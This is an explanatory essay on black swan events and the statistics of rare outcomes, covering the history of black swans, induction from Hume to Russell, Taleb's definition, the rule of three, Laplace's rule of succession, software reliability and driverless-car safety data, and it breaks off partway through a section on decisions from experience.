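# Black swan events and inferring rare outcomes from limited observation

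## What a black swan is and what the swans are meant to show

A black swan is a rare event with large consequences that past observation gave people little reason to expect, and that they explain afterwards as if they could have predicted it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist who used to work in mathematical finance, made the term famous with his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. His examples include the outbreak of the First World War, the market crash of 1987 and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

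The term rests on the older problem of how far a limited set of observations can support a conclusion about unobserved cases. The problem is acute for rare outcomes because a short record usually contains no instance of one, and so looks the same as it would if the outcome were impossible. Insurers and reactor engineers routinely have to act on such records.

### The birds

In the first century CE, the Roman satirist Juvenal called a good wife a rare bird, "very like a black swan". David Haworth, in a June 2021 *Friday essay* for The Conversation, calls the line an adynaton, a figure of speech for something absurd, like pigs flying. Versions of the line entered several European languages. The joke worked because Europeans had seen only white swans.

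Dutch sailors found that not all swans are white. In 1636 the mariner Antonie Caen noted black birds "as large as swans" off Bernier Island, on the west coast of Australia, which Haworth takes to be probably the first European sighting. The more famous sighting was in January 1697, when Willem de Vlamingh's expedition went up the river that now runs through Perth. The Australian National Maritime Museum's *Swartle Swaane drift op het Eyland Rottnest* dates the start of that trip to 10 January and traces the river's name to the birds. Alexander (1915), in *Note on the Birds Met with on the Swan River by Vlamingh*, consulted the Dutch account printed in Amsterdam in 1701. Its entry for 11 January mentions "many swans", of which the crew brought down nine or ten, but doesn't give their colour. Haworth quotes de Vlamingh himself as remarking, "They are quite black."

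The news spread slowly. The crew took three live birds to Batavia, now Jakarta, where they died before anyone could ship them to Europe. The English ornithologist John Latham gave the species its first scientific name only in 1790, and two years later a botanist on a French expedition noted black swans in Tasmania, apparently unaware that Europeans already knew of them. Live black swans reached Europe in 1804. So the European belief that all swans were white lasted for about a century after the crew's discovery, at least among people who had not heard about the swans on the river.

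### One counterexample against any number of white swans

The claim that all swans are white covers every swan, so a single black swan disproves it. A million white swans would not prove it, because the next one could still be black. Proving it by observation would require seeing every swan, including future ones.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* distinguishes deduction from induction by the content of their conclusions. A deductive argument only draws out what its premises already contain, as in the step from "this swan is black" to "not all swans are white". Induction moves from particular cases to a general statement that covers more than those cases, and the extra content may be false. Refutation can also go wrong because it depends on a correct observation, so Caen's black birds refute the belief that all swans are white only if they really were swans.

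Philosophers made the bird a stock example much later. According to Australian Geographic's *Black swan*, John Stuart Mill used "all swans are white" in 1843 to show that many consistent observations can encourage a wrong induction. Haworth credits Karl Popper with using the black swan in 1959 to distinguish verifying a theory from falsifying it.

Many people trace the example further back, to David Hume. A much-repeated sentence begins "No amount of observations of white swans" and contrasts them with the single black swan that refutes the conclusion. The blog post *Sunday Snippet* (2011) is one of many places that attribute this sentence to Hume. Taleb more carefully presents it as Hume's problem "as rephrased" by Mill, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. Hume's own sentence, also on Quotewise, is about "objects". He writes that even after we have constantly observed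 two things together, we have "no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond our experience.

Hume's sentence is much more radical than the one about swans. The swan sentence rules out inferring that all swans are white, but a person could accept it and still say that the next swan will very probably be white. Hume's sentence rules out that inference too. The philosopher Peter Lipton lays out the argument behind it in *Waiting for Hume*. To justify induction, we need a good argument that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume allows two kinds of argument. Demonstrative arguments establish necessary truths, and the uniformity of nature is not one. Probable arguments draw on experience and already assume that the unobserved resembles the observed, so they are circular. Lipton rebukes students who write that Hume merely showed we can never be absolutely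 certain about the future, because a circular argument gives no reason for its conclusion.

The milder point about swans is much older. Lipton quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus warning that particulars omitted from an induction "may contravene the universal", as an unseen black swan would contradict the claim that all swans are white. Hume might not have recognised himself in the swan story. *How We Came to Think David Hume Wrote about Induction* traces how readers took him for a champion of induction for about a hundred and fifty years, as he did himself, before he became known as its great sceptic.

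People can do statistics without answering Hume, but they have to assume something that his argument puts in doubt. Mill states this assumption openly in *A System of Logic* when he says that what happens once will happen again under sufficiently similar circumstances. He adds that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases "of a certain description", and that the only difficulty is to find what description. Europeans chose the wrong description for swans. "European swans are white" was a reasonable generalisation, but they extended it to all swans.

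In another passage on Quotewise, Bertrand Russell says that a man who had seen a great many white swans might soundly argue that all swans are probably white. The existence of black swans does not disprove this argument, he says, because improbable things do happen. If the man also knew that colour varies a lot within many animal species, he might trust the conclusion less, but he would then be using further evidence. Most questions about rare events are likewise about how probable an exception is, and people seldom dispute that it is possible.

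### Taleb's definition

In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines a Black Swan as an event with three attributes. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people concoct explanations that make it seem predictable. Taleb concedes that the discovery of actual black swans did not have an extreme impact, since it mattered mainly to ornithologists.

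In footnotes to a later edition of the same prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb distinguishes the philosophers' question of whether an exception is possible from his own concern, which is how very large exceptional events affect prediction. A naturalist who is wrong about one swan in a million loses almost nothing, but a bank that is wrong about one trading day in ten thousand may fail. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when, as in the bank's case, a few very large values dominate the total. Taleb advises people to stop trying to forecast very large exceptional events, and instead to make themselves robust to the harmful ones and stay exposed to the favourable ones, among which he counts scientific discoveries.

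The footnotes also state that a Black Swan is "not an objective phenomenon". The September 11 attacks were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators, and Taleb thinks the worst misreading of his idea is to look for a Black Swan that is the same for all observers. The colour of the swans was likewise news to the Dutch in 1697 but not to the Noongar people of south-western Australia, who had long told a story about how Maali, the swan, got black feathers from the crows after an eagle tore out the white ones. A claim that something is a black swan is therefore incomplete unless it names the observer and the time.

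When an adversary is involved, the observer's ignorance can help cause the event. Taleb argues that if people had taken the risk seriously on September 10, 2001, airliners would have had locked bulletproof cockpit doors and the attack would not have happened. He may be too confident about that, but a record of successful attacks will still lean towards those the defenders had not thought of, so past attacks are a poor guide to the next one.

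### Shocks that came to nothing

Taleb also claims that rare, consequential shocks produce almost everything in social life. In *The curse of the Black Swan* (2016), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart doubt that his definition lets anyone test the importance of surprises. If an event counts as a Black Swan only once it has had an extreme impact, we can't use a list of Black Swans to learn whether shocking surprises usually matter. That is selection bias, a fault Taleb himself often derides in others. So Mueller and Stewart take impact out of the definition, gather events that were unexpected and gripped people at the time, and look at what came next.

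Shocking events have quite often had little lasting effect. The bombing of an Air India flight from Canada in 1985 killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadian citizens, almost the same loss relative to population as the United States suffered in the 2001 attacks. Canada responded by tightening airport security and opening a police investigation. In 1983 a bomb killed 241 American troops in Lebanon; President Reagan withdrew the rest, and the episode scarcely came up in the election a year later. Shortly before the Gulf War of 1991, 27% of poll respondents reported thinking about the crisis at least once an hour and another 22% every few minutes. By the following year's campaign, even friendly audiences barely responded when President Bush mentioned his victory. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the consequences come mainly from the reaction, which is about as hard to predict as the event. They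 add that the largest improvements in human life, such as the more than doubling of life expectancy from around 35 years, came gradually.

They are right about the definition. Anyone who wants to learn from past black swans also needs to count the surprises that had little effect, to work out what share of surprises had large ones. Their own collection of cases is weaker than their argument. They chose the cases by hand, so the cases can't be used to estimate a rate, and their idea of impact is sometimes odd. They doubt that the 2011 Japanese tsunami, which killed nearly 20,000 people, will achieve Black Swan status, because it provoked no extreme reaction. Most people would count 20,000 deaths as an impact. Taleb's argument also loses little if the damage comes from the reaction to an event, since a war is a consequence even when a government could have chosen not to fight it.

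Mueller and Stewart's distinction between a harbinger and an aberration is more useful for inference. An unexpected event is a harbinger if such events are likelier than people had thought, and an aberration if it was an improbable event that happened once. American intelligence agencies took September 11 for a harbinger and expected a second, worse wave of attacks, but Mueller and Stewart note that by 2016 almost no terrorist act anywhere had done even a tenth of the damage. They think outliers will more often turn out to be aberrations. This seems too hasty as a general rule, because an event is an outlier only relative to someone's estimate, and that estimate may have been wrong. The black swans de Vlamingh saw, for example, were harbingers, because Australia had many more.

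### Black swans in an unchanging world

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that black swans can arise even in an unchanging environment, because people misjudge how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. They say most work on protecting machine-learning systems from black swans attributes them to changes in the environment.

Their model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and a reward R for taking an action in a state. In a stationary process the probabilities and rewards stay the same throughout. Lee and colleagues add two distortions, which they take from a psychological theory of how people weigh risks. A function u turns the true reward into the perceived one, and a function w does the same for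 probabilities. An action in a given state is then a stationary black swan if it meets two conditions:

- The true loss is far worse than the perceived one: R − u(R) < −C, for some large constant C.
- Its true probability P is small but above zero, 0 < P < ε, while the perceived probability is exactly zero.

Suppose a plant operator thinks a valve failure would cost 10 when it would actually cost 1,000. Then R − u(R) = −1,000 + 10 = −990, and the first condition holds for any C below 990. If the operator also assumes that this one-in-5,000 failure never happens, it is a black swan for that operator, even though nothing in the plant has changed since it opened.

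Misjudgement does not always do harm. Lee and colleagues prove that if there is only one decision to make, or only two states, the best plan in the distorted world is also the best in the real one. Roughly, the distortions change magnitudes but not their order, so the best option still looks best. The researchers also show that the two plans can differ when there are three states and two steps. More experience need not help, because the agent's estimates converge on the world as the agent perceives it, while the gap between the perceived and real value of a plan stays above a lower bound. If the operator records every valve fault as trivial, more records will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

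However, the lower bound exceeds zero only when the misjudged losses cover more than half of the range of possible losses. *Position* (2025), an AI safety paper that adapts these theorems, still concludes that black swans are inevitable wherever the environment is rich enough to allow severe, unlikely outcomes. This conclusion goes beyond the theorems, which prove that harmful cases exist but not that they always arise.

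The examples in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* are weaker than its mathematics. Lee and colleagues cite Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours, and say that only investors' perception of the firm changed in that time. But a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, so a change in perception changes the bank's actual situation. In their insurance example, people pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is only 10, so these people give the rare loss too much weight, but the definition requires people who give it none. The paper's central claim, that a stable environment doesn't protect against surprise, still holds. It is also closer to Taleb's view than the contrast with a "standard view" suggests, since his footnote already attributes the Black Swan to "epistemic limitations (or distortions)" in the observer.

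### Four ways for a record to lack an event

A naturalist wants to know whether a large region has any black swans, so she observes 50 swans there. Those 50 are her sample, and all the swans in the region are the population she wants to draw a conclusion about. Her sightings are independent trials if the colour of one bird does not change the probabilities for another. Sightings on 50 scattered ponds may be close to independent. Sightings from one flock of close relatives are not, because colour runs in families, so 50 of them may give only as much information as a handful of independent sightings.

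She also has a prior, the probability she gives to a hypothesis before she takes the 50 birds into account. Say she considers two hypotheses, that the region has no black swans and that one swan in a hundred is black, and gives the latter 10%. All 50 birds turn out white. If there are no black swans, that was certain to happen. If one in a hundred is black, its probability was 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the black-swan hypothesis a new probability of

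(0.1 × 0.605) / (0.1 × 0.605 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.063.

It has fallen from 10% to about 6%. A colleague started at 50%, perhaps because she knows, as Russell's man might, how much colour varies among animals. After the same 50 birds, she ends at about 38%.

If one swan in a hundred is black, a sample of 50 will be all white about three times in five, so chance alone could easily explain the absence of a black one. Observing more swans makes an all-white sample less likely, at a rate that one can calculate.

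More observation does not fix an incomplete list of possibilities. If the naturalist has never thought of black swans, she has in effect given them a prior of zero, and under Bayes' rule a zero prior stays zero whatever she observes. If her count sheet has columns only for white adults and grey young, she may well record the first black swan as some other species.

Selection distorts a record when some cases are more likely than others to enter it. Haworth reports speculation that black swans never established large wild populations in Europe because people thought black animals were a bad omen and drove them off or killed them. If that is right, counts of Europe's wild swans would have found almost only white ones long after 1804, however many birds people counted.

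The conditions in which data are used may also differ from those in which they were collected, which statisticians call a distribution shift. Before 1697, even a complete and accurate census of European swans would have misled a sailor bound for Western Australia. A shift can happen over time as well as between places, as with Russell's chicken and Taleb's turkey, which the farmer feeds every day until he kills them.

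## What a record without failures can prove

The naturalist who saw 50 white swans could conclude that black swans were uncommon, though some might still exist. If one swan in five were black, the probability of seeing 50 white birds in a row would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. Statisticians use the same reasoning to put an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not happened yet, such as a drug reaction or a fatal crash.

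### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of the event in each trial, and call a trial clean if the event does not occur. If the trials are independent, the probability that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p gets larger. The usual limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its probability is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence.

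| Clean trials | Exact limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The limit is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so showing that a rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The naturalist's 50 birds give a limit of about 6%, so a few percent of swans could still be black.

### What the 95% refers to

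The 95% describes how often the method works over many uses. Suppose a manufacturer tests 1,000 designs 300 times each, and every design in fact fails 1.5% of the time. About 11 designs will pass every test by luck, since 0.985³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.011. The rule gives each of those 11 a limit of 1%, which is too low. The method still meets its 95% rate, because the other 989 designs failed at least once, and the corresponding limits for records with failures all cover the true rate.

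The probability that a particular clean design fails less than 1% of the time depends on how many bad designs were in the original batch. The rule of three does not account for this number, so its 95% is not that probability.

It is also a mistake to read 3/n as an estimate of the rate, because it is a worst case. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson imagine a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. None of the first 100 patients comes to harm, so the rule gives 3%. A true rate of 3% would produce that record only one time in twenty, while a rate of 0.7% would produce it about half the time. They propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which is 0.4% here. This approximates the value that minimises the largest expected error.

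However, their formula is risky for comparisons, the use they recommend it for. In one of their examples, a national audit finds that 1 in 100 sepsis cases ends in a preventable death. A hospital then changes its procedures and has no such death in 50 patients. The rule of three gives 6%, which is too high to show an improvement. The formula gives 0.8%, and Quigley and colleagues conclude that the risk fell. But even if the risk had stayed at 1%, there would be no preventable death in 50 patients 60% of the time, and the formula would wrongly indicate an improvement in each of those cases.

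### Laplace's rule of succession

Most people would rather know how likely the next trial is to fail. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace answered this in the 18th century by assuming a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any trials.

There is a way to get his answer without calculus. Imagine that a computer runs each trial by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and that the trial fails if the number is below p. Under the uniform prior, p is itself such a random number. For n trials to be clean, p must be the smallest of n + 1 random numbers. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1). By the same argument, the probability that n + m trials are all clean is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the probability that the next m trials are clean when n already have been:

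(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With m = 1, the next trial is clean with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) and fails with probability 1/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession. After 300 clean trials, the next one has a 1 in 302 chance of failing.

A clean record gives much less assurance about a long run of future trials than about the next one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after 300 trials without a failure, the probability that the next 300 are also clean is 301/601, or 50.1%, and for the next 3,000 it is only about 9%. The probability of repeating a clean record of any length is always slightly more than one half, so a surgeon with 30 clean operations and an airline with three million clean flights both have about even odds of doing so.

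Laplace applied his rule to 5,000 years of recorded sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. The same rule gives only even odds that it will rise every day for another 5,000 years. People ridiculed him for this, but he had added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Almost everyone knows more about the sun than the uniform prior assumes, which is only that both outcomes are possible.

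### How far the answer rests on the prior

With a uniform prior, no number of observations can confirm that an event is impossible. The prior spreads probability over a continuous range, so the exact value p = 0 has probability zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero. After n white swans, the probability that the next m are also white is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls towards zero as m grows. Even after a million white swans, then, the probability that an endless series of swans will all be white is zero.

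Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who worked on the logic of scientific inference in the early twentieth century, thought this could not be right, because scientists do come to believe general laws. Their remedy was to give the law a real share of the prior. Put one half on p = 0 and spread the other half uniformly. If p = 0, a clean record is certain, and under the uniform half its probability is 1/(n + 1). Bayes' rule then gives the law a probability of

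(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After 300 clean trials that probability is 99.7%, and the probability that the next 300 are also clean is 99.8%. With the same record, the uniform prior gave a 50.1% probability that the next 300 would be clean.

Giving p = 0 a prior probability of one half is also a choice. Someone who starts with only 1% on p = 0 ends at about 75% after 300 clean trials. A high final probability also doesn't correct for a badly chosen sample. With Wrinch and Jeffreys' prior, a European who had seen 10,000 white swans would have been 99.99% sure that all swans were white.

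In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show that a "noninformative" prior, one meant to have little influence on the result, does not avoid the problem when the event has never occurred. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167.

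Beta distributions are a flexible family of priors for a probability. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior carries as much information as having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials, and *n* trials without an event turn it into Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). For the new agent, the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.8%, the same as the rule of three. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard noninformative prior, gives about 1.1%. As *a* and *b* approach zero, which some statisticians consider the purest form of ignorance, the upper limit also approaches zero. These priors are all symmetric, so they unrealistically put half their probability on reaction rates above 50%.

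Winkler and colleagues therefore want analysts to put what they know into the prior. In their example, the analyst expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgements. After the 167 patients with no adverse reaction, the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

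The argument is convincing, but the example shows how easily an informative prior can include assumptions the analyst didn't intend. The expected risk fell to a seventh of the old agent's, yet a group of 167 patients given the old agent would also have had no reactions 78% of the time, so the record is only weak evidence that the two agents differ. Nearly all of the fall comes from the shape of the prior. Beta(0.042, 27.96) puts more than half its probability on risks below two in a billion, which probably no radiologist believes. The analyst made two sensible judgements, and the rest of the prior came from choosing the beta family. Checking what a prior implies about very small risks is especially important here, because a record without failures won't correct it.

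### When a cautious limit misleads

People often choose the upper limit to be conservative. Winkler and colleagues warn that this can backfire, and give a case from Smith's family as an example. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder.

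The probability that Casey, who tested positive, has the disorder depends on how often healthy babies test positive, and none had in 13,000 tests. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. If the disorder affects one baby in 250,000 and the test catches nearly all of them, Bayes' rule gives Casey a probability of a little under 2%. If the analyst instead uses the observed false-positive rate of zero, the probability is 100%. Using the upper limit as a "conservative" error rate makes the disorder look less likely, which is incautious when deciding whether to treat a baby. After consulting medical experts, the researchers used a prior equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 tests, which gave an expected rate of one in 14,000 and a probability of 5.3%.

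They advise being candid about the inputs, reporting the full range of uncertainty and applying caution only when making the decision. Quigley and colleagues add that pessimism compounds when analysts combine several upper limits. Suppose a machine has ten independent parts, any of which can stop it, and each part has passed 300 tests without failing. The 95% upper limit on each part's failure rate is about 1%, and adding the ten limits gives 10%. But if the ten failure rates did add up to 10%, the probability of seeing no failures in all 3,000 tests would be about e⁻³⁰. The correct 95% limit on the total is about 1%.

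### Software that must almost never fail

Some industries need failure rates far lower than any test could show. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk.

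They work in hours instead of trials, and assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. For an observer who starts with no information about the rate, the probability that a program runs for another t hours after t₀ clean ones is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

In the continuous form of Laplace's result, a program that has run for some time without a failure has even odds of running for that long again without one. An observer would have to watch it run failure-free for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another 10⁹ hours without failure.

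A strong prior could make up the difference, but then the test contributes almost nothing. One simple version of their model expresses prior belief as a number of hours and adds it to the hours of testing without failure. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failure, needs a prior belief equivalent to 999,000 hours.

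Littlewood and Strigini look for something that could justify such a belief, and find the candidates too weak:

- **Debugging.** Testers find the faults that show up often first, so progress slows down. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure after the 40th failure, and 70 times after the 130th. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.
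- **A good development method.** If a method has produced n successful products out of n, the rule of succession gives the next one a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%, which is nowhere near enough, and it is unclear how similar two programs must be to count as trials of the same method.
- **Several versions by different teams.** If two versions each fail once in 10,000 uses, and independently, both fail together once in 100 million. But experiments found that separate versions fail together far more often than independence implies, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.
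- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can itself be wrong, and it covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Wrinch and Jeffreys' prior would make a record without failures much stronger evidence. If an engineer could justify giving a program an even chance of having no faults, a modest failure-free test would support predicting a very long period without failures. The dispute is therefore over whether anyone can have grounds for believing that a complex program is perfect. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed in 1993.

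They claimed that engineers who build highly reliable software won't know they have succeeded until it has been in use for a very long time. They did not claim that such software is impossible. Telephone switches in the Bell system reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Regulators have handled the difficulty of proving reliability in two ways. Aviation authorities assess how developers wrote the software and don't ask for a failure probability. British nuclear guidelines don't let a safety case claim a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, showing that probability takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a large but not unreasonable amount of testing. The British approach seems better because someone could check the claim. The international safety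 standard IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing, though *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recognises such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Human drivers are surprisingly hard to beat on paper, because they kill someone so rarely per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are at least as safe. In the United States in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, they solve the equation behind the rule of three for n:

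n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

Here C is the confidence level and R is the probability of getting through a mile without a death. With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles an hour for about 12.5 years without a death. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

The 275 million miles is a minimum. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death, and a car would need less than a quarter of the human fatality rate to have even odds of doing so. If there is one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet.

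Less severe outcomes are far easier to study because they are more common. To test for a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't drive enough test miles before selling the cars to show that they are safe with respect to deaths.

### What driverless cars have logged

Google's project became Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, and customers' trips have supplied the miles that testing couldn't. According to Waymo's published data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

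The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, than human drivers in the same areas. The second figure implies about three such crashes where the human rate predicts about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, because even the 95% upper confidence limit for three observed crashes, about 7.8, is only 13% of the human figure.

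Errors in the comparison are a more serious worry than chance. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is with current traffic, and a careful human would be harder to beat. The cities have little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also compares only surface streets and leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, as police data do for human drivers. These exclusions can matter in particular cases. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Even so, errors of this kind would have to be enormous to explain the gap between 3 crashes and 58.

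For deaths, the distance is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation requires that no deaths occur over those miles, and Waymo does not publish deaths separately from serious injuries. At the national human rate, about three deaths would be expected over this distance. If there had actually been one, the difference would not be statistically significant. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths. The national rate is also a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads.

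We can reasonably expect a car with 95% fewer of the worst crashes to kill fewer people too, but this is an inference from one kind of outcome to another, and the reductions are uneven. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, while those in which one vehicle hit another from behind fell by 48%. In Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the ways humans kill each other on the road, but it can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only driverless cars would cause.

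### When the arithmetic applies

The formulas assume independent trials. Suppose 3,000 clean trials consist of 100 groups of 30, and all the trials in a group have the same outcome. There are then only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%. Cars that run the same software can share a fault, so a thousand of them driving on one sunny afternoon may provide little more information than a few.

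They also assume a constant probability. If the risk varies from trial to trial, the rule of three still gives a valid limit on the average risk across those trials, because for a given average, a clean record is most likely when the risk is constant. But the limit may not hold for future use if the average risk changes, as it can when the conditions or the product change. Waymo gets more data by combining the miles from many software releases, but the limit then applies to the average release, not the newest. Littlewood and Strigini take a stricter view of safety-critical software, arguing that after each repair, engineers need a long new period without failures before they can trust it.

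Finally, the 3/n limit assumes that observers notice every failure. If they catch only a fraction d of failures, n clean trials limit p × d to 3/n, so the limit on the failure rate p is 3/(nd). If observers catch one failure in ten, 3,000 clean trials give a limit of 1%, the same as 300 clean trials with perfect observers. American regulators estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo corrects its human benchmark for this. Language model testers have the same problem when their grader misses most harmful answers, and they usually have no estimate of d. If observers cannot detect a certain kind of failure at all, d is zero for that kind, and no number of clean trials can limit its rate.

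## Why small samples usually contain too few rare events

Suppose 1,000 towns have each kept flood records for ten years, and each has a 1% chance of a severe flood in any year, independently of the others. About 904 of them will have no severe flood on record. The other 96 or so will have at least one, and people there who rely on the local record will estimate the yearly chance at 10% or more, at least ten times too high. The average frequency across all 1,000 records will still be close to the true 1%, even though about nine towns in ten have recorded too few floods.

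### The skewed binomial

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the number of times it occurs follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k occurrences is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The expected number of occurrences is np.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which some event has probability 0.1. On average, a person sees the event twice. About 122 people never see it and 270 see it once, so 392 see it less often than average. Another 285 see it twice, and 323 see it three times or more.

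Compared with two sightings each, the 392 people have about 513 too few in total and the 323 people have about 513 too many, so the errors cancel. It takes fewer people on the high side to balance the low side because a few of them see the event five or six times, while nobody can fall short by more than two.

Statisticians call a lopsided distribution like this one skewed. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, give the formula for the skewness of a binomial:

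(1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p))

The skewness of the binomial distribution is positive whenever the event's probability, p, is below one half, and it grows as the event gets rarer or the sample gets smaller. At p = 0.1, it is 0.60 for 20 draws and 0.19 for 200. The table shows the effect for 1,000 observers.

| Probability | Draws each | Too seldom | As expected | Too often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 349 | 387 | 264 |
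| 0.1 | 20 | 392 | 285 | 323 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 451 | 132 | 417 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 818 | 0 | 182 |

Wulff and colleagues say that most people will see a rare outcome less often than expected unless they sample forever. This is a little too strong, as the first three rows show. The claim always holds when n is below about 0.69/p, because more than half of observers then see no events at all. That means six draws or fewer for a 10% event and 68 or fewer for a 1% event. With more draws, whether the claim holds depends on the exact number. For a 10% event, 35% of observers see fewer events than expected after 10 draws, when the expected count is 1. After 11 draws the expected count is 1.1, so observers who see one event also fall short, and the share rises to about 70%. The claim is therefore safest for events that are very rare relative to the length of the record, which are the ones that matter for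 black swans.

People who see a rare event early overestimate its probability. If the event has a probability of 0.1 on each draw, 41% of people who draw five times see it at least once, and those who do estimate its probability at 24% on average. More draws would lower the estimate, but people who stop after a bad result never make them.

The cancellation helps only if someone adds up the counts. Together, the 1,000 towns have 10,000 years of records, which is enough to estimate a 1% risk quite well. If the towns instead voted on whether severe floods happen at all, about nine in ten would wrongly vote no. Pooling also fails when all the observers share the same history, such as the same few decades of house prices, because they then all make the same error.

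### Two buttons and fifteen draws

Hertwig and colleagues asked whether this skew affects people's choices. Psychologists call a choice a decision from description when people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and a decision from experience when people rely only on what they have encountered themselves. People decide from description when they use a weather forecast, and usually from experience when they cross a busy street.

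The researchers gave 100 students in Haifa three choices each, from a set of six choices between two gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each press drew one outcome at random from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at two US cents a point. In each group, 25 students made each choice. The table gives the percentage who picked the first option, which always had the slightly higher expected value.

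| First option | Second option | Read the odds | Drew samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
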